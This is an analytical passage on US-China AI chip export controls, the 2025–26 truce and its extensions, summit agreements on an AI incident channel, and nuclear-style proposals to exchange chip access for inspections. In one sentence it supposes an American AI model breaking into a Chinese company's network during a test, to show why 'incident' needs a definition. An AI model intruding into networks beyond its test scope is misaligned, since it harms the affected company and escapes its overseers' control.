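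By December the Malaysian government was more critical. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Johari told parliament that the authorities had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names and questioned how Malaysia was expected to handle enforcement (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

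Johari's question is fair. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion, and the exporters' reports go to BIS, so Malaysia could face penalties for smuggling that it lacks the information to stop. If Washington shared the names, Malaysia would gain something from the arrangement, and the two governments could compare records. That would require very little and would be a modest confidence-building step between the United States and a country it has no quarrel with.

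It is less clear how the other four governments will respond, though each has something at stake:

- **Singapore** told its parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it would not tolerate companies that used the city to evade them. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.
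- **Thailand** had some warning, because Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Washington was drafting restrictions on shipments to Thailand and Malaysia.
- **Indonesia** has a telecommunications company, Indosat, that bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai AI firm to use, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. That is more than seven times the number that now triggers the remote-access rule.
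- **Brazil** expects a very large data centre for TikTok in the state of Ceará.

These countries see chips mainly as an investment question, and they have reason to keep both Washington and Beijing satisfied. Malaysia's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that it finds the rule fair.

### China's own export controls

Chinese officials object to American controls that reach foreign companies, but China has laws and rules that do the same. Its Export Control Law took effect on December 1, 2020, nearly two years before the first American chip rule. The law lets the government take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests.

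The government has used these powers mainly on minerals, because China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. In December 2024, a day after BIS listed 140 more companies and tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned in principle the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths.

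On October 9, 2025, China went much further with new rare-earth controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had long applied its chip controls to foreign products. A foreign product needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of its value. China would review applications case by case if they were connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses.

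| Feature | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Control over foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | Rare-earth rules of October 2025 |
| List of barred foreign companies | Entity List | Control list, with 16 American entities added in April 2025 |
| Automatic extension to firms that listed companies own by half or more | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Ban on supplying the other side's military users | Military end-user rules | First clause of the December 2024 notice |

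The third row is the most striking because the two versions came only nine days apart. BIS published its affiliates rule on September 30, and China included its version in the October 9 package.

China's controls do no better than the American ones on the four tests. Beijing wrote them alone, and they place no obligations on it. But they changed the relationship by making the United States a target of controls as well as an issuer. American companies that needed magnets now depended on Chinese officials for licences, much as Chinese companies that needed Nvidia's chips depended on American officials. Neither government could tighten its controls without expecting retaliation, which gave both a reason to bargain.

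### Are the protests only tactical?

A sceptic can argue that Chinese statements are no evidence of fear, because the ministries repeat the same phrases whatever Washington does. In October 2026, for example, the Foreign Ministry complained about an "overstretching" of national security when the United States banned its agencies from using DeepSeek. Beijing also denounces long-arm jurisdiction while practising it, and it turned away most of the H200s that American officials were willing to license. On this view, the protests are meant to win concessions and appeal to other governments, and reassuring Beijing would be a waste of effort.

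China's protests against the controls barely help to show whether it truly fears American intentions or merely wants cheaper chips, since a government would protest in either case. The actions it has taken at some sacrifice to itself are more informative.

One of China's responses has been to spend on self-sufficiency. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The first two rounds came before the October 2022 rule, so Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. The third round was about 1.7 times the size of the second, which fits a growing fear of being cut off, but also fits an industrial policy that was already expanding.

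Beijing's requests for relaxation are slightly more informative. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Epoch AI's analysts think memory is also the part that most limits Huawei's output. A government protesting for effect would not need to choose its request so carefully. But the request shows a real need rather than fear, since any buyer in China's position would have asked for the same thing.

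The clearest evidence is Beijing's decision to limit purchases of the H20 and H200 even though this hurt Chinese companies, which suggests that it really fears a cut-off. China's response to the controls offers much less evidence that its officials fear an American attack or an accidental war, the fears that CBMs were designed to relieve. A promise of steady supply would address China's evident worry more directly than a promise about military AI.

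Beijing has also kept its strongest diplomatic reprisals for other disputes. It cancelled several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. It answered the chip controls mostly by restricting mineral exports. This suggests that Chinese leaders treat the chip dispute as a serious economic contest they can bargain over, at least for now.

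### The truce of November 2025

The bargain came after months of failed pauses. Larkin, in *Escalate or Stabilize?*, recounts these events from the point of view of a former American export control attaché in Beijing. Negotiators agreed on a pause in Geneva in May 2025, but each side soon accused the other of breaking it. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software, suspended licences for Chinese aircraft programmes and revoked students' visas. Negotiators repaired the agreement in London in June. In mid-September Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, and Beijing opened two trade investigations.

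The affiliates rule followed at the end of that month. It adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so if one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%, the rule covers the distributor even though it isn't listed itself. Suppliers would have to trace the distributor's owners to find out whether the rule applies.

China replied with its October package. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and each government then suspended its newest measure for a year from November 10. According to the Federal Register notice, the American suspension would spare exporters an estimated 245 licence applications. That number probably understates the effect, because many suppliers would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence.

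The agreement left most controls in place, including the American chip rules. China kept its licence requirements for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April, including dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

### Whether the truce is a constraint measure

The wording of these suspensions requires restraint, so they meet Puscas's condition for a constraint measure. Each government issued public regulations suspending, for a stated period, measures the other disliked. No other export-control arrangement between the two countries has had all of these features, and the truce does fairly well on the tests.

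**Accepted procedures.** The leaders negotiated the exchange, although each government carried out its half under its own law.

Each side learned what the other would not do until a certain date, but little about the other's long-term goals.

Both sides can read the regulations, but it is harder to observe how officials treat licence applications. China could recreate much of what it had suspended by slowing its remaining rare-earth licences. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the American account of the September 2026 summit mentions work to return shipments to "appropriate levels", so Washington evidently thought too little was arriving.

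**An obligation on the issuer.** Both sides accepted one, and both could end it.

The main weakness is that each side gave up little. Both measures were only weeks old, and a government could easily create a new threat just to have something to suspend. The Vienna Document, by comparison, limited exercises that armies had been holding for decades.

Another difficulty is that the truce protects trade, whereas CBMs traditionally deal with armed forces. It comes closer to meeting the OSCE's criteria for non-military measures, since it was reciprocal and mostly transparent. But it was not very predictable, because a year is short for a company planning a factory.

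Nor does the exchange say much about motives, because a United States that wanted lasting dominance would still have wanted rare earths. Repeated renewals might say more. Suppose that a security-seeking government is 1.2 times as likely to renew as a dominance-seeking one. From even odds, one renewal raises the estimate of benign intent to:

1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 1) ≈ 55%

After five renewals it would be:

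1.2⁵ ÷ (1.2⁵ + 1) = 2.49 ÷ 3.49 ≈ 71%

The second figure assumes that each renewal is independent evidence. If Washington renews each time because US factories need magnets, five renewals provide little more evidence than one, and the estimate stays near 55%.

### What happened when the suspensions ran out

Without a new decision, the American suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on November 10, 2026. As late as May 2026, neither government would confirm that the wider trade truce would continue (NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026)).

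Both governments extended their suspensions, but for only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on November 5, gives no reason for the length. China's Commerce Ministry announced its extension on November 9 in a short statement without further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

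| Suspended measure | Government | Original end | New end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Rare-earth and related controls of October 2025 | China | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 American entities | China | November 2026 | Two more months |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | China | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

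Suspending a ban can still leave the government much discretion. China has extended the suspension of its ban on 16 U.S. entities, but exporters still have to apply to the ministry before selling them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The fourth row is the most interesting for chips. When the ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, the suspension of controls on gallium and the other metals had ten days left, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Beijing extended it on November 24 (*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Zhou described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility". China kept its ban on supplying American military users, which the suspension had never covered.

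The truce therefore survived a new American chip control, which is some evidence that reciprocal restraint works. The remote-access rule did not breach the truce's written terms, which covered other measures, but China's Commerce Ministry said it broke the leaders' consensus. A wider agreement would need to state which new controls each side had promised not to issue. It would also help if suspensions renewed automatically unless one side gave several months' notice.

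### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The last two meetings produced agreements about AI itself.

In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which they agreed to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. That could matter if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese company's network during a test, because officials would need to know whether to use the channel before deciding what to say.

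Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A communication channel fits that view, but shared inspections of data centres probably do not.

On November 19, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

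The Chinese account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article does not mention guardrails, military decisions or chips. A commitment that appears in only one government's account is weak, because the other can later deny having made it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

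| | Accepted procedures | Information about the issuer | Confirmation open to both | Obligation on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truce suspensions (2025) | Yes | Some | Mostly, the rules are public | Yes, but temporary |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Agreed in principle | When officials use it | Yes, once it exists | Slight, to answer |
| Human role in military AI (November 2026) | None published | Little | No | Yes, on the American account |

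The incident channel is the closest of these to an undisputed confidence-building measure, because it resembles the 1963 hotline. The agreement on military AI would commit both governments to leaving decisions to people when they might otherwise be tempted to hand them to AI, but neither could tell from outside whether a person had really made a decision.

### Did the two tracks affect each other?

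BIS filed the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. American officials had prepared for a Chinese response, according to the Hindustan Times article *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the meeting went ahead.

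The separation between the safety talks and the controls was deliberate. BIS issued the rule, but its announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the talks with Chinese officials about the incident channel. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that the agreement on human involvement has "nothing to do with competition", and he is pleased that "remote access has been curtailed". American officials were apparently content to pursue safety talks and export controls at the same time, without using one to obtain the other.

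Beijing had not always kept the subjects apart. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions, and no second round followed under Biden. Nothing comparable happened in public in 2026. This could mean that Chinese leaders now value the safety talks for their own sake or, less encouragingly, that the commitments were too vague to be worth withdrawing.

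Any argument that the tracks helped each other would have to rest on the trade negotiations. Larkin credits them with reducing additions to the Entity List in 2025 and delaying the affiliates rule, so diplomacy did restrain controls for a while. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks that easier subjects such as farm trade can also build "more mutual trust". But American policy on chips tightened in November, after the scandal at Nvidia changed the politics in Washington.

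Any harm is harder to see because it would consist of agreements that the two sides did not reach. A Chinese official has little reason to offer data-centre inspections to a government that has just restricted the renting of chips abroad. But the September agreement was just as vague, and it came two months before the rule. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the two tracks ran in parallel with little contact.

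That may become harder to sustain over the winter. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, the main suspensions end on January 10, and the new licence requirement applies to foreign data centres with large Chinese customers from February 17.

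## Access in exchange for safeguards: the nuclear precedent and proposals for chips

In the 2025 truce, each government suspended a threat in return for the other doing the same, and neither let the other inspect anything. Nuclear trade involves a more ambitious exchange, in which a country lets inspectors check its nuclear plants and other countries sell it nuclear technology. Most proposals for a bargain over AI chips borrow from this arrangement.

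### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* shows how three articles tie that promise to trade and disarmament:

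- Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also forbids members to sell them nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, unless the material comes under safeguards.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
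- Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race.

The second half of Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an export control. Unlike the American chip rules, it comes with a promise that a country that accepts inspections has a recognised claim to peaceful nuclear technology. That claim is limited, because no supplier has to sell any particular reactor.

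The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the safeguards. Each state counts its nuclear material and reports the totals. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, take independent measurements, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities.

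Safeguards also benefit the inspected state. The Arms Control Association explains that they let a country use nuclear energy without others worrying that it is secretly building a weapon. Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programmes had long competed, went further in 1991 by setting up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

The bargain can also fail. A member may withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Inspections also did not protect Iran's nuclear plants from attack. In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began, according to an IAEA (2026) report. Any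 government considering opening its data centres to foreign inspectors now has to take this into account, though Iran's own conduct makes it an awkward example.

### Inspectors in America and China

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. During the treaty negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors might disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. On December 2 President Johnson promised to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in its history of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy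 Agency*, credits the two offers with helping to win over the main industrial countries.

Inspecting every plant covered by the offer would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states together. Australia suggested full inspections only for plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. The American agreement took effect in December 1980. The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities, and the agency chose two power reactors and a fuel factory to inspect.

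The United States alone decides which facilities are on the list for possible IAEA inspection, and it can remove a plant that takes on national security work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that more than 250 of its licensed facilities have been on the list and that the IAEA has inspected twelve of them since 1980, fewer than one in twenty. Hiroshima for Peace found that only one American site, a storage facility, was under safeguards in 2022.

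In 1985, China made its own offer to open some nuclear plants to inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that Western diplomats saw it as an attempt to raise international confidence in China, which was planning many nuclear power plants. The newspaper described such offers as partly a "confidence-building measure". China has since submitted 30 facilities, including an enrichment plant, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

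The offers were weak signals of peaceful intent because they left out everything military, so a state bent on dominance could have made them too. Johnson's offer worked because Japan and West Germany had a commercial worry, and the offer addressed it by subjecting American firms to the same procedures as Japanese and West German firms. China's evident worry about chips is also largely commercial, so a similar gesture might achieve more than its small military value suggests.

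### Clubs of suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada and the United States said India had broken its agreements with them by using material they had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, which had never joined the NPT, called the explosion peaceful. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that seven supplier countries responded in 1975 by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports.

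The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and cooperated in it throughout the Cold War. Neither was a target of the controls, and each wanted assurance that the other would not sell to countries it had refused to supply. A shared export control can build some confidence between rivals in that position. China joined in 2004, so the United States and China already belong to the same export control group and help revise its lists.

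European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* says the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a reputation in the Global South as a closed club of industrialised countries, but considers the charge of discrimination a misperception. Critics have often called the group a cartel. Batool, in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, argues that its 48 members need clear rules for admitting countries that have not joined the NPT. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has refused to admit India and Pakistan because they are outside the treaty. Yet in 2008 it exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with such countries.

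Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, tell one another about sales they have refused. If a member approves a sale of dual-use goods that another refused within the past three years, it must notify the rest within 60 days. The reports are confidential and China is not a member, so the exchange may reassure Japan about Dutch exports but gives Beijing no information.

The results of the four tests depend heavily on whether a state is inside or outside an arrangement. The table is written from the perspective of the state whose access the suppliers control, except for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other.

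| | Accepted procedures | Information about the issuer | Confirmation open to both | Obligation on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | Yes, by agreement with the IAEA | Little | Only through the IAEA, mostly about the buyer | Yes, but vague |
| Voluntary offers | Yes | Some, about civil plants | Through the IAEA, at very few sites | Slight |
| Argentina and Brazil (1991) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
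| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No | Published guidelines | No | Only to other members |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Published lists | No | Only to other members |

### Proposals for a chip bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to set standards and inspect data centres, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would do for chips what Article III of the NPT does for uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

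| Proposal | Who gives what | Who checks | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate their own advanced AI and share its benefits; they deny chips to non-members | An international body and other members | Chips and benefits, if admitted |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Importing states regulate advanced AI and track their chips; exporters let them buy the newest chips | The International AI Agency | A way to qualify for the newest chips |
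| International AI Agency that includes China | States with leading developers accept monitoring and perhaps inspection | The agency | Evidence about American data centres |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state keeps track of its chips and keeps them from terrorists and small hostile states | Each government, perhaps with inspections between rivals | No chips, but less risk from third parties |

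O'Keefe proposes sharing benefits to answer a familiar complaint about the NPT, that the states with the technology get more out of it than the rest. This is also the riskiest part of his plan, because a country could accept chips and models, then leave and keep them. Members would review one another's compliance, including that of the United States. At first, though, the arrangement could resemble "a 21st-century version of COCOM", with the United States and its allies at its core. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, and says that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and remained outside.

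One clear advantage of the Secure Chips Agreement over American end-use controls is that nobody would have to decide whether a particular model is civilian or military, because access to chips would depend on how a country regulates its AI developers. Inspectors would ask whether a developer had reported a large training run, tested the model and protected it from theft. Belfield suggests starting with a register of advanced chips, built from reports by six companies including Nvidia and TSMC.

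Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies. He thinks general hostility between the two powers, Chinese resentment of the chip controls and American fear of espionage will probably keep China out. China would then have to meet standards written by others and accept inspections by an agency in which it had no say. Belfield anticipates this complaint and replies that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Chinese companies have been able to apply for the H200 since January 2026, though Nvidia's newer chips remain unavailable to them.

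An agency that included both powers would come much closer to passing the four tests, because its inspectors would report on sites in Tennessee as well as Inner Mongolia. American companies and the Chinese government might resist it equally strongly. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield proposes limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. He also describes a rival proposal for an organisation that would certify countries rather than inspect companies. Governments would accept this more easily, but Beijing would mostly learn that American regulation met a standard, and much less about what any American laboratory was doing.

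Hendrycks and colleagues see China mainly as a fellow supplier, much as the Soviet Union was in the NSG. They argue that careful American control of chips may encourage China to control its own, since neither country wants terrorists to get them. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons after 1991. A closer precedent is the nuclear security centre that China and the United States run together in Beijing, which by China's count has organised more than 300 events in ten years.

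But *Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on each power being able to sabotage the other's AI projects. It argues that this threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, which could show that a data centre runs only everyday services and is not worth attacking. It compares these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Inspections would also show a rival what to attack, so many officials would probably trust them only if the threat of sabotage were withdrawn first.

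Some conditional schemes offer rivals no access. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposes lower limits for chips without security features, to give manufacturers a reason to add them. Buyers in some countries could get only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had features such as location verification. The plan excludes China and Russia because Burga thinks a determined state might defeat the safeguards. It builds on an exception in the diffusion rule, most of which BIS has since withdrawn, but his reason for excluding China would apply to any bargain that relies on accurate reports from the chips.

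### Counting chips and counting uranium

Inspectors can count chips more accurately than they can measure nuclear material. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the measurement uncertainty alone is enough for ten bombs, and the agency also has to rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors could get an exact count from the serial numbers.

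A limit on the number of chips would weaken faster than a limit on plutonium. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as in 1968, but better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, then after three years 100,000 chips could do work that takes 800,000 today. Negotiators would have to revise the limit often, and each revision would reopen the bargain.

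Chips also lose their bargaining value much faster than uranium does. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because a country cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling chips. If it cheats, its hardware will be obsolete within a few years and nobody will sell it more.

### Peaceful and military use

Nuclear inspectors can get a clue to what uranium is for by having a laboratory measure its enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Chips have no comparable physical sign of their intended use. O'Keefe calls the gap between the two technologies glaring, because AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

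Even in nuclear technology, the line between civilian and military use is blurred in places. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, bomb material. India's device came out of civilian trade, and Article V of the NPT provided for peaceful nuclear explosions. The IAEA therefore checks whether material has left declared peaceful activities and does not judge a government's intentions. A chip agreement that limited the size of training runs would likewise apply regardless of purpose. It would constrain the most powerful models on both sides but do little to keep ordinary computing away from armies, which is Washington's stated aim for its controls.

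### Suppliers and a rival that makes its own

Judging by the number of suppliers, chips seem easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. All the crucial companies are in the United States or in places allied with it. The NSG needed Soviet cooperation, which gave Moscow a say in its rules. Washington can restrict chips without Chinese cooperation, so it has much less reason to offer Beijing a say.

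Offering chips in exchange for safeguards is a weaker bargain with China because it has its own chip industry, whereas the NPT offered technology to countries that mostly could not build reactors alone. The United States and the Soviet Union managed their rivalry through separate treaties that limited both arsenals and gave neither side any technology. The early treaties relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory. An agreement between the United States and China might resemble those treaties more than the NPT.

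For now China is somewhere between a customer and an equal. It still has much to gain from access to American chips because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's, but Beijing has already turned away most of the H200s. As Huawei improves, access becomes a weaker reward for accepting inspections.

### Whether the supplier would accept inspection

The United States has already let international inspectors into some of its nuclear plants, which sets a precedent for inspecting American data centres. Copying the 1967 offer exactly would achieve little, because its exception for national security would probably cover the laboratories that China most wants to know about. Australia's rule for choosing sites would instead limit inspections to facilities of advanced design. For AI, those would be the few largest data centres, so the cost would be modest.

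Equal inspection may not appeal to Beijing either. In its 2026 report on the NPT, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security situation. It also rejects joint disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, saying that China's arsenal is "nowhere near" theirs. Applied to chips, the same reasoning would have the United States open its data centres first, because it has far more computing power. American officials would be unlikely to agree to that without a Chinese commitment to follow.

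China's practice on nuclear exports suggests that it accepts supply on conditions. It requires buyers to use its nuclear goods peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards and ask permission before passing the goods on. Washington attached similar terms to the H200. The ministry objects to export controls used as a "decoupling" tool. A modest first offer could respect both positions. Each government would list several civilian data centres, an outside body would choose two or three from each list, and inspectors would follow the same procedures in both countries.
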